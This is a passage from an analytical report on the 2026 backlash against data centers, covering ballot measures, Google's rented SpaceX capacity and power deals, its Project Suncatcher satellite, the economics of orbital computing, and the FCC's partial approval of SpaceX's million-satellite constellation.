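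All seven Illinois measures went against data centers, but some were advisory questions, which tell officials what voters want without binding them. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of the results, also includes referendums on the zoning of particular sites, agreements with developers and rules that would require voters to approve future projects. Mahoney's (2026) headline, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, is slightly overstated because many of these towns voted on a general rule rather than a project.

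The wording of the questions is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. A "yes" restricted data centers in some towns and allowed them in others, so a habit of voting yes or no would have helped data centers in some places and hurt them in others. But the towns were not a random sample, because residents or officials had to put each question on the ballot, and they were most likely to do so where a dispute had already started. The results are therefore strong evidence about towns with an ongoing dispute but much weaker evidence about towns that have never had one.

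Voters' reasons were similar to those in the year's polls. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney adds pollution and connects the results to campaigns that Black environmental organizers had run for years.

### What the winners had promised

Heatmap News reported that the "overwhelming majority" of the winning candidates for Congress and governor had supported stronger rules or moratoria. Those are very different promises, because a governor could tighten the rules by making data centers pay for their own power lines, which Google could accept more easily than a ban.

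Ohio's Senate race was the most prominent example. Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his campaign, called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

It is harder to show that data centers decided races like Brown's. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 87% called them at least some factor, according to DCD's *NBC exit poll*. The voters who gave those answers leaned heavily toward Democrats. Many of them would presumably have chosen the Democrat anyway, and voters asked about a prominent issue may say it mattered even if it didn't change their vote.

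Heatmap News concluded after the election that the issue had probably changed few votes. In September, Data Center Watch had also found "limited evidence" that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decided elections, even though it sells reports on the political risk to developers. The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found that nearby data centers had mixed effects on the vote in rural counties, according to a summary on the planning site Planetizen.

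Ballot measure results were much clearer than those of candidate races, probably because the measures dealt only with data centers. A voter who disliked data centers could vote to restrict them and still support a candidate who wanted to build them.

Later in November, some leading House Democrats and some newly elected ones called for a national moratorium on new data centers. They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, who wanted "an immediate change to the status quo". A moratorium would need a majority in both chambers and the signature of President Trump, who has dismissed the opposition as a "China PR thing", according to a PolitiFact headline that Data Center Watch lists. Congress is therefore unlikely to stop construction soon. State and local officials have more immediate power over it, but many of the new governors will not take office until January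 2027.

### Renting chips from SpaceX

In early June 2026, less than a month after the news of the launch talks, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips in SpaceX's data centers on Earth. SpaceX disclosed the contract in its IPO filing. AFP's *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* reports that Google pays a reduced fee while SpaceX brings the chips into service, then $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. The monthly payments over those 33 months total about $30 billion. The Straits Times' headline figure of $38.7 billion is probably the same sum in Singapore dollars.

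The full rate works out to nearly $8,400 a month for each chip, including the supporting processors, memory and other equipment. Google gets access to working computers without rezoning land or waiting for its own grid connection, because SpaceX has already dealt with both. For a company short of computing power in 2026, that is much quicker than building a new campus or a satellite.

Google may end up paying less than the total, because either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice after 31 December. If Google gave notice at the start of January 2027, it would have paid the full rate for about six months, or roughly $5.5 billion. SpaceX could also end the contract and take back the chips, so Google would be taking a risk if it relied on them instead of building its own data centers.

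Google described the deal as "bridge capacity" to meet higher than expected demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. It did not blame residents or utilities. But Google needed temporary capacity only because new capacity takes years to build, and local approvals and grid connections account for much of that time. The contract is reasonable evidence that Google was short of computing power on Earth in 2026, but it doesn't show how much of the shortage came from surging demand rather than slow construction.

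In late November, Musk said that Google wanted more computing capacity from SpaceX, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). He also said that electricity was a bigger obstacle than chip supply, and that SpaceX could expand quickly because it generates its own power. Musk was promoting a product, and neither company had announced a larger deal, a price or a date. But the claim is plausible, since Google had said in June that demand was higher than expected, and new sites still took years to connect to the grid.

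### Bringing its own power

Google's energy chief, Amanda Peterson Corio, wanted the industry to try "all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial", according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. Google was already pursuing several, most of them meant to shorten the wait for electricity.

The largest is its purchase of Intersect Power, the developer with about 10.8 GW of solar, storage and gas projects. Owning a developer lets Google plan a power plant and a data center together, so that the data center needs less power from the grid or can start before a new transmission line is ready. The plant also adds supply, which could ease capacity prices in regions such as PJM.

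However, TechSpot notes that dedicated power supplies can add to local opposition, especially when they burn natural gas or need major new utility equipment. A solar farm large enough for a data center also takes far more land than the data center itself. Intersect therefore helps Google more with utilities than with residents, and its projects still need their own permits.

Google also has flexible-demand agreements with some utilities, which can get a site connected sooner. When the grid is short of power, the company can reduce a site's use by postponing work that isn't urgent, such as part of an AI training run, or moving it to a data center in another region. According to headlines in TechRadar, Google has formed an alliance with the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Emerald AI to develop data centers that adjust their electricity use to conditions on the grid.

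Flexible demand can hold down costs for other customers, because the utility needs fewer power plants and lines for peak hours. It does little to reduce noise, water use or the loss of farmland. Neighbors could be worse off if a data center reduced its use of the grid by running diesel generators instead of slowing its computers, so a town would want to know which method an agreement allows.

### Promises to towns and other customers

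Corio described three further commitments in the fall of 2026, as TechRadar reported. Google prepays for grid upgrades over 15 to 20 years in more than nine states, posts restoration bonds, and has stopped using nondisclosure agreements with local governments.

Prepayment is a response to a common complaint about household bills. Fortune quoted a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who said the cost of infrastructure improvements "doesn't go to the developer" but to the utility's customers. By committing money in advance, Google takes on much of the risk that a data center closes early or uses less power than promised.

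But prepaying for a substation doesn't stop a data center from raising the price in PJM's capacity auctions, which all customers pay. Google would have had a better answer on power lines for the Indianapolis residents who chanted "We won't pay Google's bills," but only a partial one on their monthly bills.

A restoration bond is a financial guarantee that money will be available to clear or repair a site if its owner abandons it. It matters most to rural towns that worry about being left with a huge empty building on former farmland if demand for AI collapses. The bond covers costs only up to its stated value and pays out after the damage is done, so it doesn't help people whose main concern is noise or water use while the data center is running.

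Ending nondisclosure agreements is the change most closely connected to Google's own defeats. A councilor in Indianapolis and two city officials in St. Charles had signed such agreements for projects linked to Google. Companies use them to hide their plans from competitors and to keep landowners from raising their prices. But the agreements prevent officials from answering basic questions at hearings, and residents may assume that a company withholding its name is concealing something worse.

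Google may have had little choice but to be more open. Data Center Watch reports that anger over nondisclosure agreements has led some states to restrict them, and Relae named transparency as one of the main themes in the year's cancellations. Openness also has a drawback for Google, because opponents learn sooner which project to organize against and can campaign against a famous name. Superior passed its moratorium after Google's role in Hermantown became public.

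It is unclear whether these commitments have won Google any approvals. In TechRadar's account, Corio did not credit them with winning over any particular town. Google has secured sites during this period, including Hermantown and its $15 billion project in Missouri, but local governments may have approved them for the jobs or tax revenue. The best evidence would be a council that rejected a Google data center and then accepted a similar one after the company offered bonds or prepayment.

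Most of the Indianapolis council had opposed Google's project despite its promise of 40 years of property tax payments. The new commitments may be more persuasive because they address more specific fears, but they give residents who object to the building's location no reason to change their minds.

### How the spending compares with Suncatcher

Google's first Suncatcher satellite carries four TPUs, but its solar panels supply only about 1 kW, enough to run one chip at a time for roughly 20 minutes per session, TechRadar reported. The contract with SpaceX covers about 110,000 chips on the ground. The two kinds of chip differ, but adjusting for that would not change the comparison much.

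The costs can't be compared directly because Blue Origin did not disclose the price of Google's 2029 launch and the satellites' cost isn't public. But one month's rent at the full rate would pay for 12 Falcon 9 launches at SpaceX's 2026 list price. The Blue Origin flight will carry only a few racks' worth of computing and leave only months before the rental contract expires.

The difference in scale shows that Google was relying on data centers on Earth for the capacity it needed through 2029. It doesn't show that Google expected orbital data centers to fail, since research projects usually start small. If local opposition and slow grid connections were causing Google immediate trouble, it was responding mainly with rented chips, power plants and agreements with utilities.

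### Did inexperienced developers cause the backlash?

Corio blamed much of the local backlash on newer, less experienced developers, but named none of them. Some cases fit her description. In early 2026, San Marcos, Texas, turned down a $1.5 billion campus proposed by the little-known Highlander SM One, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. Natelli Investments, also far less known than Google, withdrew a project in Wake County, North Carolina.

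Newcomers also tend to announce more than they can build. SemiAnalysis found that they commonly seek publicity by announcing gigawatt-scale campuses with very early opening dates, sometimes before ordering the equipment that takes longest to arrive. That finding concerns delays, but it gives some support to Corio's argument, because a town can spend months fighting a large project that its developer could never have financed, and pass a moratorium that also applies to Google.

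Corio's claim requires newcomers' proposals to fail at a clearly higher rate than those of established companies, and neither Relae nor Data Center Watch has published that comparison. Companies that had never run a data center accounted for 52% of planned capacity in Aurora Energy Research's count. A list of their failed projects isn't enough to support the claim, because they would account for about half of the capacity refused even if residents treated every developer alike.

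Established companies have lost or struggled often enough to cast doubt on the claim that experience and good conduct overcome local opposition. Oracle has faced resistance, according to TechRadar. In Warrenton, several council members lost their seats over Amazon's plans, and QTS, one of the industry's largest developers, abandoned the Digital Gateway after years in court. Google withdrew from Indianapolis despite decades of experience, and South Dublin refused its extension because of grid limits, which better conduct would not have changed.

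Secrecy makes the claim even harder to test. In Franklin Township, Google's Deep Meadow Ventures appeared to be an unknown newcomer until its lawyer named Google. In St. Charles, the link to Google emerged only after CRG Cumulus withdrew its proposal. A tracker that sorted projects by the name on the application would count some opposition to Google's projects as opposition to newcomers.

The restrictions of 2026 also apply to developers regardless of experience. Zoning bans ended four of the 16 projects in Relae's third-quarter count, and the bans that Ohio towns passed in November apply equally to Google and to a company founded last year. Inexperienced developers may have made the backlash worse, especially where they promised too much, but the evidence doesn't support blaming them for most of it. If large companies apply under their own names from now on, it will be easier to tell whether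 towns treat them differently.

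## Google's first satellite and the dispute over cost and permission, October to December 2026

A SpaceX Falcon 9 carried Google's first Project Suncatcher satellite to orbit from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 1 October 2026. Within weeks, the satellite was running an AI model. By then, Google's head of data center energy had put the cost of computing in space at up to 100 times the cost on Earth. On 25 November, a federal regulator approved part of SpaceX's plan for up to a million computing satellites. The decision was an early test of whether a company needs less permission to build data centers in orbit than in a town.

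### What the prototype can do

The satellite's 1 kW of solar power can run only one of its four TPUs at a time. Each session lasts roughly 20 minutes, according to TechRadar. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) gives 15 minutes and attributes the limit to heat. If heat is the limit, bigger solar panels alone would not allow longer sessions. Travis Beals, who leads the project, said the radiators are among the satellite's heaviest parts. His team is working on more efficient cooling.

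Google's first result was a haiku about being in space. Gemma 4, one of Google's AI models, wrote it while running on a TPU aboard the satellite, which sent it down while passing over Svalbard, Norway. Google called this the first AI response from a data center-class TPU in orbit. The claim is narrow because only Google designs TPUs. Starcloud had launched an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and was running AI models on it within weeks.

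The haiku shows that a TPU can still work after a launch, when individual parts can experience 50 to 100 times the force of gravity. The flight will provide less evidence about radiation. Google's laboratory tests imply about nine silent errors per chip per year in orbit. Even if the satellite ran a 20-minute session on every orbit, that rate would produce only about two errors during its one-year mission, too few to confirm the estimate.

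A single satellite also cannot test the laser links that the whole design depends on. Beals called the first flight "a very minimal test". Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the links, for a total of three, one more than it first announced.

### How many satellites would replace a data center

Matching one 1 GW data center would take a million satellites like the 1 kW prototype. Google intends to build its clusters from larger satellites, and its competitors are planning larger ones too. *Starcloud has ordered Starlink lasers for a network of orbital data centers* describes two of them, an 8 kW satellite due for launch in January 2027 and a later 200 kW model.

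| Satellite | Power | Number needed for 1 GW | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's prototype | 1 kW | 1,000,000 | not given |
| Starcloud's next satellite | 8 kW | 125,000 | 56,000 tonnes |
| Starlink v2 mini, Google's comparison | 28 kW | 36,000 | 20,500 tonnes |
| Starcloud-3, planned | 200 kW | 5,000 | 15,000 tonnes |

The last row is a target for Starcloud-3, which would weigh 15 kg per kilowatt, less than half of Turyshev's lowest estimate. Starcloud-3 would need SpaceX's Starship rocket, which Starcloud's Philip Johnston thinks may be ready for customers in mid to late 2028.

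Sightline's February forecast implied that 4.8 to 8 GW of the ground capacity due in 2026 would open late. Google has announced only one large launch before 2030, the Blue Origin flight. If that rocket carried ten one-rack satellites drawing 100 kW each, they would provide 1 MW of capacity, about 0.02% of 4.8 GW.

SpaceX's plans are much larger, but the number of launches limits how quickly it can carry them out. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) calculates that regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. At 100 tonnes per flight, those launches could carry 14,500 tonnes a year. That would be 1.45 GW of computing at SpaceX's target of 10 kg per kilowatt, or 0.25 to 0.43 GW at Turyshev's weights. Even if SpaceX used all of those flights for computing in both 2029 and 2030, it would launch no more than 2.9 GW over the two years.

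The planned version of Starship with twice the capacity would double these figures. Orbital data centers could then replace the lower estimate of data center capacity due in 2026 but delayed. They could do so by the end of 2030, but only if the satellites met SpaceX's weight target and Starship carried nothing else, including new Starlink satellites. By the start of December 2026, Starship had reached orbit twice. Many of the delayed data centers should have opened by 2030, so orbital computing would more likely add to them than replace them.

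### Five estimates that measure different things

Amanda Peterson Corio and Beals largely agree, although her figure of up to 100 times the ground cost seems to contradict Google's own project. Beals told NPR on launch day that he did not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on Earth within five years, and Google's $200-per-kilogram launch price was always a forecast for the mid-2030s. Their statements and the other prominent estimates cover different dates and different costs.

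| Source | Estimate | What it compares | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corio, Google | Up to 100 times the ground cost | Data centers, with no breakdown | Apparently the present |
| Beals, Google | Not cheaper than the ground | Cost of computing | Until at least late 2031 |
| Google's design paper | Roughly equal, at $200 per kg | Yearly launch cost and electricity | Around 2035 |
| Four independent models that Canales reviewed | About 1.5 to more than 3 times the ground cost | The same computing capacity | Not given |
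| Elon Musk | Orbit overtakes the ground | Computing added each month | End of 2028 |

TechRadar's account of Corio's remarks does not explain how she reached her figure, but launch prices can show when it would be plausible. If a satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt and travels on a shared flight at $7,000 per kilogram, launch would cost $56,000 per kilowatt per year when spread over five years, or 19 to 98 times the price of electricity on the ground. Corio's figure may refer to the cost of power, since she is Google's energy chief.

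The figure is harder to defend for a whole data center. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, read it as $5 trillion per gigawatt in orbit, or $5 million per kilowatt. That implies a ground cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, or $50,000 per kilowatt. Launching 40 kg on a shared flight would account for only $280,000 of the $5 million. A hand-built prototype might cost that much per kilowatt, but mass-produced satellites should cost far less. Chips are also a large part of a data center's cost, and they cost about the same in orbit and on the ground.

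Musk's forecast concerns quantity rather than price. He posted that the orbital computing SpaceX deploys each month would probably overtake computing on the ground around the end of 2028. If he meant all new data centers worldwide, SpaceX would have to launch about half a gigawatt a month just to match Sightline's count for 2025. At SpaceX's target weight, that would take 50 Starship flights a month, or 600 a year, about four times the number regulators have cleared. The forecast would be easier to meet if he meant only SpaceX's own ground sites, but those had also been growing quickly.

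The independent models are the most useful for judging a mature system. Canales uses them, along with limits on launches, cooling and chip life, to conclude that SpaceX might build a pilot fleet but not hundreds of thousands of satellites. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite internet company that formally opposed SpaceX's application, so he may not be neutral. Still, his range is much more favorable to orbit than Corio's.

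### The assumptions behind the gap

The biggest disagreement is over the launch price. Starcloud has used $30 per kilogram, although its chief executive cited $500 in March, according to a chart on Canales's site. In Google's cost model, $30 per kilogram gives a yearly launch cost of about $120 per kilowatt, which is less than the cost of any electricity in Google's comparison. At $500 per kilogram, the yearly cost rises to about $2,030 per kilowatt, which would be competitive only where power is expensive. SpaceX's advertised price for a full Falcon 9 is still almost seven times the $500 figure.

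The estimates also differ partly because of weight. Turyshev's heaviest design would cost nearly six times as much to launch as one that meets SpaceX's target. How long the satellites last affects the results too.

None of these comparisons includes the cost of waiting for power on Earth. SpaceX's finance chief told investors in October that new computing equipment on the ground pays for itself in under a year at current rental rates, TechRadar reported. TIKR, an investment research site, calculated that orbital equipment that costs 100 times as much and rents for the same price could take up to a century to pay for itself, or about a decade if it costs ten times as much. By the same arithmetic, equipment that costs one and a half to three times as much would pay for itself within three years, less than the five years Google expects a satellite to last.

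Computing in orbit could therefore be profitable before it is cheaper than on the ground, provided that customers cannot get enough computing capacity on Earth. This is the best economic argument for linking orbital computing to delays in data centers on Earth. But it depends on rents staying high, and SpaceX's finance chief had an interest in making them sound attractive. More chips and data centers may bring rents down before anyone can launch gigawatts of capacity.

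### What the federal regulator approved

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) assigns radio frequencies to American satellites, so a company needs its approval to communicate with a computer in orbit. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 for a system of up to a million satellites, which it later named Starmind. The FCC invited public comments until 6 March (FCC, 2026), and its Space Bureau issued the decision on 25 November.

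The FCC described the approval as the first in American history for a constellation of data centers. Its order reads "granted in part" and "deferred in part", as EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) noted, and it has four deadlines:

- 25 November 2033: one working satellite
- 25 November 2035: 100,000 satellites
- 25 November 2038: 500,000 satellites
- 25 November 2040: the full million

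To meet a deadline, each satellite has to reach its assigned orbit and work there, not just launch, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

SpaceX could easily meet the first deadline, but the second would be difficult. If it had only one satellite in 2033, it would have to add about 137 a day for two years, then about 365 a day until 2038 and 685 a day until 2040, not counting replacements for failed satellites. By March 2026, SpaceX had launched a little over 10,000 Starlink satellites in total.

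SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive both the deadlines and the usual bond, a deposit that an operator can lose if it does not build. The FCC imposed deadlines but, under new rules, required no bond, so SpaceX can hold the license until 2033 at little cost even if it builds nothing. The FCC did not judge whether the plan would make money, which it considers outside its role, so its approval allows SpaceX to try but is not evidence that orbital data centers will work.

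### What it deferred

The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding space debris only for satellites below 600 km, which covers two of the six altitude bands in the order. The other four start at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and obtain a change to its license before using them.

Headlines about permission for a million satellites described a maximum, and this restriction meant SpaceX could not yet deploy most of its preferred constellation. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*, filed in March 2026, includes a sample layout with 998,240 satellites, all between 686 and 1,002 km. Under that layout, no more than 1,760 of the million satellites could go in the two lower bands. SpaceX called the layout only representative, so it might move more satellites into those bands.

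The FCC normally requires satellites in these orbits to burn up in the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX wanted the option of moving some of its satellites to higher orbits or into orbit around the Sun instead, but the FCC postponed that decision. Reentry also poses problems at this scale, because if a million satellites each lasted five years, 200,000 would come down every year, or nearly 550 a day.

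Google could face similar questions. Its example cluster would fly at 650 km, above the 600 km limit the FCC set when it accepted SpaceX's debris plan. That limit applies only to SpaceX, but Google would also have to show how it would remove its satellites, and its design places them much closer together than SpaceX's.

### Interference and crowded orbits

Amazon Leo, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, the main professional body for American astronomers, each petitioned the FCC to refuse the application. The FCC denied all three petitions. Amazon and Viasat compete with SpaceX in satellite internet, and Amazon's sister company, Blue Origin, has proposed 51,000 orbital data centers, according to *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026). Their commercial interest is a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them.

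Viasat warned that radio signals from so many satellites would interfere with other systems. SpaceX replied that Viasat had wrongly assumed every satellite would transmit by radio at the same time. Starmind would send almost all its data by laser to other satellites and use radio only when a laser link failed.

The FCC made much of this promise binding. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX may use its two radio bands only for backup and emergency control. It must also tolerate interference from others and stop any transmission that causes documented harm. These rules address most of Viasat's objection during normal operation. They may work less well if a fault disables thousands of laser links at once, because many satellites might then need their radios at the same time.

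Amazon argued that Starmind would crowd low orbit and form a "wall of satellites" in the way of other companies' rockets. SpaceX answered that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km, a figure it calculated by treating each orbital path as a ring 1 km thick. The layout has 1,544 rings, and their combined volume does come to about 0.005% of the total.

The calculation is correct but is little help in judging collision risk. Satellites move at more than 7 km per second, and many paths can cross within a small share of the total volume. About half of the sample constellation would fly in near-polar orbits, with more than 11,000 satellites following one another around each ring, roughly 4 km apart. The other half would circle closer to the equator and cross those paths repeatedly. These satellites would also pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit, so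 the promise of near-constant sunlight does not apply equally to both halves.

SpaceX has a strong safety record, built mostly in orbits where the thin upper atmosphere pulls a dead satellite down within a few years. In March it reported only one inactive satellite in orbit, after launching more than 10,000. It also shares its satellites' positions with other operators about once an hour and plans to test new ones at low altitude first. At 1,000 km, however, a dead satellite could stay in orbit for centuries. If 1% of a million satellites failed and could not steer, other operators would have to avoid 10,000 of them.

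NASA did not oppose the plan outright, but it asked for more information about how SpaceX would dispose of old satellites and keep gaps open for launches, and whether the lasers could disturb instruments on other spacecraft. SpaceX promised to coordinate with the agency. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist quoted in *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), called the plan "a fantasy" and warned that one collision could set off a chain of others.

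### The night sky and the atmosphere

Astronomers object that Starmind's satellites could be larger than Starlink's and fly higher, where they would stay in sunlight longer after dark. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) quotes the American Astronomical Society as "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. The society fears the approval will undermine decades of federal spending on telescopes. *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* (Keith, 2026) reported that astronomers were still warning about the satellites in early December.

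SpaceX aims to keep its satellites fainter than magnitude 7, which would make them barely visible to the naked eye even under the darkest skies. It is testing shades and ways of turning reflective surfaces away from Earth. Astronomers recommend that limit, but SpaceX is not legally required to meet it. Sensitive telescopes can detect objects far too faint for a person to see.

Orbital data centers pose a more basic problem for infrared telescopes, which detect the heat that the satellites have to give off. SpaceX can darken a satellite in visible light, but the radiators will glow in the infrared as long as the computers are running. The company admits that no widely accepted limits exist for this glow and is working with the National Science Foundation, a federal research agency, to develop some.

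Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) reports that environmental groups objected to the FCC approving the plan without an environmental review. They were concerned about pollution, debris and harm to wildlife. Rockets release exhaust during launch, and satellites that burn up on reentry leave metal particles such as aluminum oxide in the upper atmosphere.

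SpaceX argued that the federal law on environmental reviews does not cover activities in space, and noted that a federal appeals court had upheld earlier FCC decisions to approve Starlink satellites without a full review. One of those decisions relied on European studies that found the effect of reentering satellites negligible compared with other human activity. But those cases concerned thousands of satellites, not a million. SpaceX acknowledged gaps in the science and proposed to start with a much smaller fleet so researchers could measure the effects before it expanded.

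The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, and no other American agency considers those effects when licensing satellites. A town council can reject a data center because of its noise, water use or appearance, whereas the FCC can study equivalent complaints about a satellite and still conclude that it has no power to act on them.

### What stays on the ground

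Moving computers into orbit also shifts some of the disruption to areas near launch sites. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses each Starship launch and reviews its environmental effects. SpaceX's 100 GW goal would need more than 3,000 launches a year, but even 3,000 would mean almost three a day at each of the three sites Canales counts. People living nearby would face noise, road closures and restricted airspace.

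Receiving stations should cause fewer disputes. Starmind would pass its data to Starlink satellites, which already communicate with ground stations, and the backup radios would use stations that the FCC has already authorized. A station also needs far less land and power than a data center. But a busier network would need more stations, and they would have to be in several countries if satellites are to send down results without long waits.

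Chip factories are harder to avoid, because an orbital data center would use the same kinds of chips as one on the ground, plus spares. These factories use large amounts of electricity and water, and they need local zoning approval and utility connections like other large industrial sites. Factories for solar panels, satellites and rocket fuel would also have to expand.

Orbital data centers should still affect fewer communities, because one chip factory can supply many data centers. They would compete with households for electricity in PJM's capacity auction only indirectly, through the factories. SpaceX's filing emphasized that orbit saves land and cooling water, but its claim that orbit is the most sustainable option depends on how much launches and reentries pollute, which the company was still proposing to study.

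### One federal approval and hundreds of local ones

If Starmind's satellites averaged 100 kW, a million of them would supply 100 GW. On the ground, that would take about 400 data centers of the average size in Sightline's February count. Most would need separate approval from local officials, and residents could try to stop each one. SpaceX obtained a single federal approval that, at least on paper, covers the whole constellation.

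Many members of the public submitted comments to the FCC, but they had no hearing in their own town and no councilor to vote out. The residents of Franklin Township stopped Google by persuading their city council, and nobody living under Starmind's orbits has comparable influence over the Space Bureau. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, a Trump appointee, had also publicly criticized Amazon on 11 March, five days after it petitioned against SpaceX. He told the company to focus on its own delayed satellites instead of filing petitions.

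Dealing with a single regulator helps SpaceX only while that regulator supports its plans. A developer on the ground who loses a rezoning vote can try another county, but SpaceX has no alternative to the FCC. If a later administration rejected its debris plan for the four higher bands, the company would lose access to nearly all the orbits in its sample layout at once.

The decision also affects other countries. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, argued that choices with global consequences "should not be made through domestic licensing alone". Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States is responsible for SpaceX's activities in space and must show due regard for other countries' interests. Radisic wants countries to coordinate through United Nations bodies and possibly adopt new rules. They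 may be slow to agree on new rules, since Chinese state media reported earlier in 2026 that China was planning its own orbital data centers.

The approval gives Google no rights and matters to it mainly as evidence that a large application can succeed. Smith cites a list of nine companies planning orbital data centers, five of them American, and by late November the FCC had approved only SpaceX's application. Google would need separate FCC approval for a full constellation. If SpaceX, its supplier and competitor, objected, the objection would come from the largest operator in orbit, whereas Amazon's and Viasat's objections came from smaller ones.
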